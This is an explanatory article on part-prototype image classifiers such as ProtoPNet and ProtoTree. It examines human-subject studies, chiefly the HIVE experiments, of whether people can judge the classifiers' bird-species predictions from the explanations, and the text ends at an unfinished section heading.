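# Do part-prototype explanations help people judge an image classifier's decisions? The human-subject tests

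## What a part-prototype explanation shows and what a test with people can measure

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely regions of a photograph match prototypes, which are small patches of its training images. The matches serve as the explanation of the answer, in the form "this looks like that". For example, the head of this bird looks like that head, which belongs to a clay-coloured sparrow. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) described the first such network, ProtoPNet, and was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research that followed, covering 53 papers from leading venues, 42 of them about images.

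Part-prototype networks address a problem with ordinary deep networks, which classify well but whose calculations nobody can follow. Most explanation methods use a separate procedure to estimate, after the network is trained, which parts of the input mattered. In a part-prototype network, the matches between image parts and prototypes are steps in the calculation itself. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they can use the matches they see.

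Most of these experiments use CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a photo dataset of 200 bird species. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that it holds 11,788 images, with annotations marking each bird's outline, the location of its parts and its visible attributes. Birds suit these experiments because related species often differ only in a detail that a prototype can pick out, such as a wing bar or a patch of colour, and because few participants know the species well enough to answer without the explanation.

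### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images. On CUB, this network turns a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encodes what the network extracted from that area of the photo. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in total.

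For each prototype the network measures the distance to all 49 feature vectors, keeps the closest one and converts the distance into a similarity score:

$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $p_j$ is the prototype, $z$ runs over the 49 feature vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A close match gives a high score, and the score sinks towards zero as the distance grows. The network then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for every class $k$:

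$$S_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

The model predicts the class with the highest total. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A last round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

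To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that there are only two species, A and B, with two prototypes each, that the weights across species have reached zero, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The distances below are made up.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest region | Similarity score | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 0.05 | 3.04 | A |
| Wing of A | 0.25 | 1.61 | A |
| Head of B | 0.60 | 0.98 | B |
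| Wing of B | 0.15 | 2.04 | B |

Species A gets 4.65 points and species B gets 3.02, which the usual conversion turns into probabilities of about 84% and 16%, so the network predicts A. The wing in the photo matched species B better, but the head's match to species A counted for more.

Suppose the bird in the photo was really a B. The table and the display would be the same, so a person could catch the error only from the pictures, for instance by noticing that the head in the photo does not much resemble the head of A. Such errors are common enough to matter. The single ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues trained on cropped CUB photos misclassified between 20% and 24% of the test images.

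People can't look at a vector, so the prototypes need a visible form. During training, the network learns to place patches of a species near that species' prototypes and away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photo of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to one place in one photo. To show the prototype, the program scores that whole photo against it, enlarges the 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photo, and draws a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

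The user sees a row for each prototype: the training photo with its patch, the new photo with a box around the matched region, a heatmap of the match, the similarity score and the weight. Chen and colleagues show a red-bellied woodpecker whose head matches one prototype with a score of 6.499 and whose wing matches another with a score of 4.392. These scores are not percentages, and a newcomer cannot tell whether 4.392 is high. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, the user also cannot tell whether colour, shape or texture produced a high score, and the box may enclose several things at once.

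### Prototypes in a tree, and heatmaps without prototypes

ProtoPNet's full account of one CUB decision contains 2,000 scores. To shorten this account, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) introduce ProtoTree in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. ProtoTree is a decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. The network again finds the region of the photo closest to the prototype, but it converts the distance $d$ into a similarity of $e^{-d}$, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the photo goes right if the similarity exceeds 0.5, meaning that the part is present, and left otherwise. The path ends at a species. In the paper's opening example, a red chest and a black wing are present, a black stripe near the eye is absent, and the answer is Scarlet Tanager.

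A ProtoTree for CUB needs about 200 prototypes, and a path through it has eight decisions on average. A prototype's absence from the image counts as evidence in a ProtoTree, but hardly does in a trained ProtoPNet. One poor match in ProtoPNet affects one term in a sum, whereas a wrong decision in a ProtoTree rules out every species on the other branch.

A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that shows which regions counted towards the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known way to make one. The method takes an ordinary trained network and a class, say "tiger cat", and calculates how strongly the score for that class would respond to a change in each of the network's last feature maps, the grids that record where in the image a learned feature occurs. It adds up the maps with these sensitivities as weights, drops the negative values and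 stretches the result over the photo. The heatmap shows where the evidence for "tiger cat" lies, but it doesn't show what that region resembles, because there is no second picture for comparison. A ProtoPNet display has a heatmap too, but it also shows the training patch that the region matched, and Chen and colleagues base their case for prototypes on this difference.

### The claim under test

Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet has a transparent reasoning process, qualitatively similar to the way ornithologists or physicians explain a difficult identification. Nauta and colleagues write that when a ProtoTree misclassifies an image, a user can easily find the responsible branching point by following the decisions. The experiments test the practical claim behind such statements, that seeing the matches lets a person judge the decision.

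For an explanation to help someone judge a decision, the display has to show the calculation accurately, and the person has to be able to draw the right conclusion from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same division for heatmap explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and call the second condition largely untested. A part-prototype network largely meets the first condition by design, because the matches determine the answer. The design does nothing to ensure the second, since a person could follow every step of the sum in the table above and still have no idea whether the bird is an A.

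"Judging the decision" can itself mean at least four things, and studies often run them together.

One question is whether the prediction is right. A birdwatcher or a doctor wants to know this, and the answer depends on the world as well as on the model.

A test can also measure whether people can tell what the model predicted. A user may do this perfectly even when the model is wrong, and a user who knows birds may fail by naming the true species instead of the model's prediction.

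Prototype coherence means that a prototype shows a recognisable part. Nauta and colleagues found a branching point in one of their trees that separated the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by a green leaf, since terns in the training photos usually appear against sky or water. Anyone can recognise a leaf, but it isn't part of a bird, so coherence covers relevance as well as recognisability. A prediction based on the leaf may well be right, and neither relevance nor recognisability guarantees a correct one.

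The last question is whether the two patches look alike. Elhadri and colleagues rightly treat this separately from the prototype's meaning, since a prototype may clearly show a beak while the region the network matched to it shows a foot. Nauta and colleagues had already noticed in their own trees that it was not always clear why the model scored a match so highly. If the network's similarity scores differ from people's judgments, "this looks like that" misinforms the reader even when the sum is correct.

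### Three tasks

Researchers have turned these questions into tasks whose answers can be counted. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests in which real users do their real work from tests in which lay people do a simplified version of it. Experiments in which online workers judge bird photos belong to the second group. They are cheap enough to run with many participants, but it is uncertain how well their results apply to experts at work.

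In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and say whether they think the prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four candidate classes and pick the correct class. Both tasks come from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a Princeton study that hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. The chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 50% for agreement and 25% for distinction.

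The distinction task is harder to pass just by trusting the computer. A trusting participant can accept every prediction in the agreement task, but must choose between competing explanations in the distinction task. The distinction task is also less like ordinary use, where a system gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it.

The simulation task asks for the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it forward simulation, and Baer and colleagues use it as a measure of understanding, as distinct from trust or from how well person and machine do together. It is easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests on text and tables and set out what a sound one requires:

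- The explanation must not give the answer away. A participant who sees the totals 4.65 and 3.02 needs only to pick the larger number, so Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and asked about another.
- There has to be a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations.
- Right and wrong predictions should appear in balanced numbers. If the model is right four times out of five, a participant who names the true class scores 80% and need not have understood anything about the model.
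- Participants must answer every item, or an explanation that covers only a few easy cases will come out too well.

Baer and colleagues chose artificial time series over photographs because people can often solve an image task by eye, whatever explanation they are shown. On CUB, for example, a participant could ignore the patches and compare the whole bird in the training photo with the whole bird in the new one.

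### Why a control condition matters

In the agreement task, the acceptance rate is the share of predictions that participants judge correct. It means little unless the study reports it separately for right and wrong predictions. Accepting wrong predictions is overtrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, calls this over-reliance and discusses it alongside under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. An explanation should produce a gap between the two acceptance rates, with participants accepting right predictions often and wrong ones rarely.

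Even the split rates do not show what the explanation contributed. To measure that, a study needs a control condition, in which a comparison group sees no explanation or a random one. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Group | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct, if half the predictions are right | Judgments correct, if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
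| With explanations | 75% | 60% | 57.5% | 68% |
| Control | 60% | 45% | 57.5% | 59% |

People who saw explanations accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. The control group accepted 45% without explanations, so the explanations account for 15 of the 60 points. They also raised acceptance of right predictions by 15 points, so participants became no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The share of correct judgments still rose by nine points, as the last column shows, because most predictions were right and participants accepted more of them. That rise can look like evidence that the explanations improved people's judgment.

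For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study of reliance on AI advice, compares conditions with and without natural-language explanations and analyses the trials with correct and incorrect advice separately. The paper cautions that a rise in appropriate reliance does not prove that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

Chance is a weaker baseline than a control group, though sometimes it is the only one available. Kim and colleagues compared their participants with chance because, once the class names are hidden, a person without an explanation has no basis for an answer. This is reasonable for the distinction task, where such a person would presumably pick one of four blank options at random and be right about 25% of the time. But in the agreement task, a person asked whether an unseen prediction is right has no reason to say yes exactly half the time, and may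 say yes far more often because they generally trust computers. Accepting more than 50% of wrong predictions is overtrust by definition, but a control group is needed to show that the explanation caused it.

Comparison with a blank control also can't show which part of the display helped people. A prototype comes with a photo of a bird of the predicted species, and that photo alone may help. To attribute a benefit to the matching, a study has to give the control group something comparable, such as training photos of the same species with patches marked at random.

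## Telling correct from incorrect predictions: the Princeton study of 2022

In 2022 Kim and colleagues presented HIVE at the European Conference on Computer Vision. They knew of no earlier experiment in which people judged explanations from ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to compare these two part-prototype networks with two heatmap methods. Eleven of the studies used CUB, a dataset of bird photos. The other eight used ImageNet, a large collection of photos of all kinds of objects, and covered only the heatmap methods.

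The two heatmap methods were Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that produces a heatmap for each class, showing the evidence in each small region of the photo. It adds up the values in each heatmap and predicts the class with the highest sum. Its heatmaps are therefore part of the calculation, like ProtoPNet's matches, whereas Grad-CAM estimates afterwards which regions mattered.

### Who took part and what they saw

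Kim and colleagues recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers lived in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, and earned about $12 an hour. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

Each study had ten groups of five workers, and each group judged a different set of photos. An agreement study covered 100 photos, ten per worker, and the model had classified half of them correctly. Each session began with a plain description of the method and one example each of a correct and an incorrect prediction. The workers then did the task, rated their own understanding, and said how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

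The workers never saw species names. On the ProtoPNet agreement screen shown on Kim and colleagues' conference poster, the model predicts "Species 2", and every prototype comes from a photo of Species 2. The worker judges the prediction by choosing one of four answers, from fairly confident that it is correct to fairly confident that it is incorrect. There is no neutral answer, so every worker has to either accept or reject the prediction.

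### What the displays left out

The full explanations were too complex for a ten-minute online task, so Kim and colleagues simplified them, which affects what the results can show.

According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers took a ProtoPNet that another team had trained and removed 331 of its 2,000 prototypes, which left a model with an accuracy of 79.9%. Participants saw pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the region of the new photo that the network had matched to it. The pairs appeared in random order, without heatmaps, similarity scores, weights or totals. The agreement task showed prototypes of the predicted species only, and the distinction task showed those of four species.

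Kim and colleagues left out the scores and weights to make the display easy for newcomers to follow and to have participants rate the similarity of each pair without knowing the model's score. The participants' ratings turned out to bear little relation to the model's scores. But the scores and weights decide how much each match counts. In the invented example with species A and B, the head of A added 3.04 points and the wing of A only 1.61, but a HIVE participant would have seen nothing to show that one pair counted more than the other. The study therefore tests whether people can judge a prediction from its matched patches, not whether they can judge it from the complete explanation that Chen and colleagues proposed.

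The task was also long. Participants in the distinction task saw four photos with four species per photo, and about eight prototypes per species remained on average, so a participant who rated every pair rated roughly 130. The ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the heatmap studies.

Kim and colleagues had to change the distinction task more for ProtoTree, because they found in pilot tests that paths of up to ten decisions overwhelmed people. Participants followed the model's decisions as far as the last two branching points, then decided for themselves whether the prototype at each one was present in the photo. Their two yes-or-no answers led to one of four species. Participants in this task therefore complete the model's calculation, while those in the other distinction studies choose between finished explanations.

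### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

The next table gives the acceptance rates on CUB in the agreement task. The last two columns hold calculations from these rates, explained below.

| Method | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
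| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% | 0.09 | −0.37 |

Participants accepted most of the correct predictions and more than half of the incorrect ones with every method. Kim and colleagues report that participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing, averaged over the methods. ProtoPNet had the lowest acceptance rate for incorrect predictions, at 53.6%.

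The ProtoPNet figure is also uncertain. Each participant saw only five wrong predictions, and participants differed widely, with a standard deviation of 35.9 points. With 50 participants, the average has a standard error of about five points, so the data are also consistent with a true rate of 50%. The study therefore doesn't establish that people shown ProtoPNet explanations lean towards accepting wrong predictions. The gap between ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM, at 67.2%, is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence given that there are several such comparisons.

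An acceptance rate depends both on how well a person can tell right predictions from wrong ones and on how readily the person says yes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each display gives the participant an impression of how right the prediction is. Across photos, these impressions follow one bell curve for right predictions and another, with a somewhat lower average, for wrong ones. The participant accepts a prediction whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

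Let $H$ be the acceptance rate for right predictions and $F$ the rate for wrong ones. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero when people cannot tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Bias, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means people lean towards accepting predictions. For ProtoPNet, $z(0.732)$ is about 0.62 and $z(0.536)$ is about 0.09. Their difference, $d'$, is 0.53, and minus half their sum, $c$, is −0.35. For Grad-CAM, the two values are 0.59 and 0.45, so $d'$ is only 0.15.

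A $d'$ of 0.53 is small. If half of the predictions were right, even a person with no bias towards yes or no would judge only about 60% of them correctly, or 53% with Grad-CAM's $d'$ of 0.15. Bias differed less between the methods than sensitivity did, and all four groups leaned towards answering yes.

These values are approximate because they come from averages over 50 people. If participants used different thresholds, as the large standard deviations suggest, calculations from pooled rates tend to understate how well a typical participant can tell correct from incorrect predictions. A better estimate would require each person's answers. The README of Kim and colleagues' code lists the page templates and the scripts for running the studies, but does not mention the participants' responses.

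Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that each method used a different model, so participants judged different errors. The model used with Grad-CAM heatmaps classified 81.0% of CUB's test photos correctly, ProtoTree 81.7%, ProtoPNet 79.9% and BagNet 74.2%. A weaker model probably makes some cruder mistakes, which are easier to catch with any explanation, and this may partly explain BagNet's good results.

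### The photos that come with a prototype

ProtoPNet's display also had the advantage over the heatmaps of showing participants several birds of the predicted species, since each prototype comes with the training photo it was cut from. Participants given heatmaps saw no such photos, and with the species' name hidden, they did not know what Species 2 looked like.

Kim and colleagues noticed this imbalance and ran the heatmap agreement studies again with three example photos from the predicted class. The supplementary material gives the results for CUB:

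| Display | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM with example photos | 83.2% | 63.2% | 60.0% | 0.62 |
| BagNet with example photos | 83.6% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 0.84 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% | 0.53 |

With the photos, Grad-CAM participants did as well as ProtoPNet participants, and BagNet participants did somewhat better. The photos raised acceptance of correct predictions by eight to eleven points and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones by two to four. They therefore did more than make people more trusting, since that alone would have raised both rates.

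So the advantage ProtoPNet had over Grad-CAM disappears once both groups can see the predicted species. The simplest explanation is that participants compared whole birds, judging whether the new photo and the training photos could show the same species. The patches and boxes may have added nothing, or they may have helped a little. We can't tell which from HIVE, because no group saw the training photos without the matches.

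Kim and colleagues say people still accepted wrong predictions because a strong network's top answer is often convincing even when it is wrong. This is easy to believe on CUB, where a network may confuse two sparrows that look nearly the same, and a participant who accepts its answer makes the same mistake.

### What the rates mean for a model that is usually right

In the agreement task, half of the predictions were wrong. Outside an experiment, a model with 80% accuracy, about that of the ProtoPNet in HIVE, is wrong one time in five. Suppose such a model classifies 1,000 photos, and a user accepts and rejects its predictions at the same rates as the ProtoPNet participants.

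| | Model right (800 photos) | Model wrong (200 photos) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 586 | 107 | 693 |
| User rejects | 214 | 93 | 307 |

Of the 693 predictions that the user accepts, about 84.5% are right, which is only slightly better than the 80% for all predictions. But the user also rejects 214 right predictions, so about 70% of the rejections are mistakes. Overall, the user judges about 68% of the photos correctly (586 correct acceptances and 93 correct rejections), which is worse than the 80% they would get by accepting every prediction.

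The user's judgments are more accurate than accepting every prediction only if the model's accuracy is below about 63%, because only then does the user catch more errors than they reject right answers. Few people would want to use a bird classifier with accuracy that low.

The rejections still contain some information. If the user passed all 307 rejected photos to an expert, the expert would find and correct 93 errors, compared with about 61 if the user had picked 307 photos at random. The display therefore helps the user decide which photos to have checked again, although 107 errors would still get through.

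The calculation assumes that people keep the same rates when most predictions are right, but they might not. After a run of correct answers, a user may accept more predictions, including more wrong ones, which would bring the share of correct judgments closer to 80%.

### Four candidates instead of one

Kim and colleagues regard the distinction task as their main test. With heatmaps, each worker saw ten photos, five of which the model had misclassified. Each photo came with four heatmaps, one per class. The classes were the model's four highest-scoring ones when it was right, and its top three plus the true class when it was wrong. Workers also did a simulation task on the same heatmaps, picking the class they thought the model had predicted. Chance is 25% for every figure in the table.

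| Method | Picks the true class, model right | Picks the true class, model wrong | Picks the model's class, model right | Picks the model's class, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

ProtoPNet came first in the agreement task, where Grad-CAM was barely better than guessing. The order reversed in the distinction task, where Grad-CAM participants picked the right species 71.2% of the time and ProtoPNet participants 54.5%. The results of either task alone would therefore be misleading about which explanation is better.

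Part of the reversal probably comes from how Kim and colleagues prepared the heatmaps. In the agreement task, they scaled each Grad-CAM heatmap separately, so its strongest point had the deepest colour and a weakly supported class looked as vivid as a strongly supported one. In the distinction task, they scaled the four heatmaps together, which preserved the differences in intensity. The network's predicted class could then stand out by its colour, so participants could find it without thinking about the birds, and it was the correct answer whenever the network was right.

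The figures for misclassified photos fit this account. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the class the model had predicted 53.6% of the time, well above chance, but picked the true class only 26.4% of the time, which is chance level. The heatmaps gave them some information about the network but none about whether it had made a mistake, which is what people need to know when checking predictions.

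ProtoPNet's participants had no such cue, since their display showed no totals or scores. The study was right to leave out the totals, which would have given the answer away, but for the same reason it should not have put the heatmaps on a common scale. As the studies stand, the distinction task favours Grad-CAM and the agreement task favours ProtoPNet, in both cases probably because of an extra piece of information rather than the form of the explanation.

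The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree participants saw only photos that the model had classified correctly, four per worker for ProtoPNet and ten for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues say that they cut the number of ProtoPNet photos, and kept to the correct ones, because its explanations are so complex. This is a serious limitation, because catching an error means noticing that another species' prototypes match better than those of the species the model chose, and the distinction task never tested this for prototypes. HIVE therefore doesn't show whether ProtoPNet's 54.5% would have fallen to chance on misclassified photos, as Grad-CAM's result did.

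Even on correct predictions, participants picked the right species only 54.5% of the time, though the network had picked it every time from the same matches. Participants saw no weights or scores, and they had to compare species that the network ranked as the closest alternatives. Their accuracy was roughly twice what guessing would yield, which shows that they got something from the matches but not that they could follow the network's decision.

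### The weak results for ProtoTree

In the distinction task, ProtoTree participants picked the right species 33.8% of the time, which required getting two yes-or-no decisions right. If the two decisions were equally hard and independent, participants got each one right about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model had classified every photo correctly, so each mistake was a disagreement with a model decision that had led to the right species.

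Kim and colleagues concluded that the poor results for ProtoTree do not come from online workers being unable to read decision trees. Before the main task, they tested participants on a toy tree that sorts fruit into five classes through three decisions. Participants read through one example and then did two exercises, on which they scored 86.5%.

The exercise partly supports this conclusion. It shows that the workers could follow a short tree with clear questions, but a path through ProtoTree is longer and its questions have no words. Each question shows a patch of a training photo, a region of the new photo, and the model's decision of "present" or "absent", and the participant has to guess which feature of the patch matters.

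Kim and colleagues also checked whether they had asked the wrong question. In the first version of the agreement task, participants rated the similarity of every prototype, which ignores the order of the decisions. In a second version, participants picked the first step at which they disagreed with the model. They judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, compared with the 53.6% that the researchers report for the first version. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. (The share of correct judgments in the table is 51.6%, slightly below the reported 53.6%, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

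Kim and colleagues' example screen for the second version suggests why the change did not help. The model reaches its answer, "Species 105", in nine steps, and in eight of them the prototype is absent. To check the prediction, a participant has to agree eight times that something is missing from the photo. In most of these steps, the prototype's photo shows a bird of another species, so the participant learns little about Species 105 from it. A ProtoPNet display would have shown several photos of the predicted species. The heatmap participants improved when they saw such photos, so the lack of them may explain much of ProtoTree's poor result.

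### What participants thought of the explanations

Participants rated their understanding of the method on a five-point scale after the introduction, after the task, and after learning their score. Across all 19 studies, the averages were 3.7, 3.8 and 3.5, between "fair" and "good". In the ProtoPNet distinction study, the average was 4.1 after the introduction, the highest of any study at that point, and fell to 3.9 after the task and 3.7 after participants learned their score.

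The early ratings measure how sensible an explanation sounds, and "this looks like that" sounds sensible. The drop in ratings after the feedback confirms that they were a poor guide to performance. One participant, who had thought they had a good idea of how the model worked, wrote, "I was surprised that my score was not very much higher than random guessing". Several others said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had done better than expected. Studies that ask people whether they understand an explanation, without testing them, would record the 4.1 but miss how poorly it reflected performance.

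The last question concerned accuracy. Participants imagined that they could use another model that gives no explanations, and said how accurate this "black box" would have to be before they would prefer it. For ProtoPNet, the three situations were identifying birds for scientific or educational purposes, labelling large numbers of bird photos for monitoring biodiversity, and identifying a sick bird so that it could get the right treatment. The black box had to beat the explained model by the following margins, in percentage points:

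| Study | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, agreement | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| ProtoPNet, distinction | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| ProtoTree, agreement | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Average of all 19 studies | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

Kim and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer a model with explanations and want a model without them to be more accurate. The participants' written answers partly support this interpretation. Some wanted to be able to check the model's reasoning when the stakes were high, while others said they would accept a black box that was one point more accurate.

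The size of the margins deserves less weight. The ProtoPNet screen listed the model's accuracy as 79.9% and had a scale from 70% to 100%. Values picked at random would average 85%, a margin of about five points, which is close to the low-risk answers. The margins also shrank as the explained model became more accurate. In the agreement studies without example photos, participants wanted a black box with an accuracy of between 84% and 89% for high-risk use, whether the explained model scored 67% or 82%. Many of them may have had a round figure for an acceptable model in mind, and the margin would then depend on how far the explained model fell short of it. The increase with risk doesn't have this problem, because each person answered for all three situations.

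Participants valued the explanations more than their results on the agreement task justify. They wanted several points of extra accuracy before they would give up the explanations, even though, at the rates they had just shown, relying on them would lead participants to reject more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

### Did the explanations cause the trust?

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates for wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They say people tend to believe that a prediction is correct when they see an explanation for it. Showing that the explanations cause this belief would require a comparison with people who saw the same predictions without explanations, and HIVE had no such group.

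The researchers explain in a footnote that they compare results with chance because, with the class names hidden, people without an explanation have no basis for an answer. This reasoning is sound for the distinction task.

For the agreement task, the reason explains why a control group could not have discriminated between right and wrong predictions, but the claim of confirmation bias concerns the acceptance rate. The meaning of ProtoPNet's figures depends on how often such a group would have said yes:

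| If the control group accepted | Effect of the display on right predictions | Effect of the display on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +23 points | +4 points |
| 65% | +8 points | −11 points |
| 80% | −7 points | −26 points |

In the first row, the prototypes create some overtrust but add much more justified trust. In the second, they help people both accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. In the third, they make people more sceptical of all predictions, especially incorrect ones. HIVE's data fit all three. The third row is plausible because a participant who assumes that a published bird classifier is right four times out of five has good reason to accept most of its predictions even without prototypes.

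Experiments on other tasks that did include such groups cast doubt on the idea that explanations are the main source of trust. The closest to HIVE is *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people guessed ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction. The researchers measured trust by how close the guesses came to the prediction. Guesses by participants who saw good heatmaps were at most about one year closer to the prediction than guesses by those who saw the prediction alone, and even faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower trust.

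In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants who saw explanations adopted the model's prediction about as often as those who did not (p = 0.66). Participants who saw the model's confidence adopted the prediction more often, with the increase concentrated in cases where the confidence was above 70%. This is relevant to HIVE, where Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's displays by removing a number that reflects the strength of the evidence.

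*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a pattern similar to HIVE's result for ProtoPNet, but for written answers from a language model. Participants often accepted right answers, and their performance fell to around 50% on wrong ones. However, the two groups without explanations did about as well as the best of the other groups. They judged 95 and 87 of 120 answers correctly, compared with 92 for participants given text explanations.

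None of these experiments involved prototypes, and none hid the answer from its control group, so they can't supply the missing figure. They do show that people can accept many wrong predictions even without explanations. The need for a control group was well known by then. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, notes that conditions without explanations are a common baseline and matter most when it is unclear whether explanations have any effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), every group judges the same four problems, and the baseline group sees only the question and the model's answer. HIVE's design has drawn other objections. For example, *Analyzing HIVE Flaws and Part-Prototype Models*, by Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, reports problems with the way its questions are asked.

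Kim and colleagues could have added a control group while keeping species names hidden, as HIVE does. They had already built a version of the agreement screen that showed three photos of the predicted species beside the heatmap. Removing the heatmap would have left participants something to judge without revealing the species' name. Paying 50 workers $12 an hour for seven-minute sessions would have cost about $70 before fees. If that group had also judged 60% of the predictions correctly, the photos alone would account for all the benefit people got from ProtoPNet's matches in the agreement task.

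## Whether people and the model see the same similarity: the Princeton ratings

Even a careful reader can misjudge a ProtoPNet explanation when the network's similarity scores for image patches don't match what the reader sees. The argument goes back to *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), in which Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that people can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. By adding noise too faint to see, they got a ProtoPNet to match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. When they trained networks on JPEG-compressed photos of half the species, the scores for those species dropped sharply on uncompressed photos that look almost the same. Neither experiment involved human participants, and they describe the paper as a call for caution.

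Kim and colleagues took their ProtoPNet from this team and tested the claim on people, as part of the HIVE studies.

### How participants rated the pairs

Participants rated each pair of prototype and matched region as 1 (not similar), 2 (somewhat not similar), 3 (somewhat similar) or 4 (similar). The scale has no midpoint, so participants had to choose between similar and not similar for every pair. Kim and colleagues had tried precise similarity scores in early trials, but the task proved too hard.

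*HIVE* hid the model's scores, so participants could not copy them. According to its supplementary material, it also shuffled the prototypes, because ProtoPNet normally lists them from highest to lowest score, which would have revealed much the same information.

In the first version of the paper, the example screen for the distinction task tells participants that the pairs are in random order. The one for the agreement task tells them that the pairs run "from high similarity to low" and that the model gives more importance to the pairs with higher similarity. If participants worked from that screen, they had a strong hint about the model's similarity scores, and their ratings may agree with the model more than they would have without the hint.

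### ProtoTree: almost no relation

ProtoTree's similarity scores always lie between 0 and 1, so Kim and colleagues could compare them directly with the ratings. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relation.

The paper reports neither a p-value nor the number of data points, but the design allows an estimate of that number. Ten sets of ten photos, with about eight prototypes on each path through the tree, make about 800 pairs. If each pair is one data point, the data are consistent with a true correlation between about −0.01 and 0.13. If each of the roughly 4,000 individual ratings is a data point, the range is narrower, so the correlation is very weak either way.

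Careless ratings would lower the correlation, but not enough to explain a value this small. Even if only a quarter of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in how similar people found the pairs, and the rest was chance, correcting for the chance variation would raise the correlation to only about 0.12.

How to interpret the correlation of 0.06 also depends on the spread of ProtoTree's scores. On the example screen in the first version of the paper, one of nine scores is 1.00 and the other eight lie between 0.00 and 0.11. If that is typical, the correlation mostly depends on whether participants gave higher ratings to the few prototypes that the model found in the photo than to the many it did not. A correlation this low would then mean that they rated the first group hardly any higher, which would be strong evidence that the network and these participants saw similarity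 differently.

### ProtoPNet: a test with about ten data points

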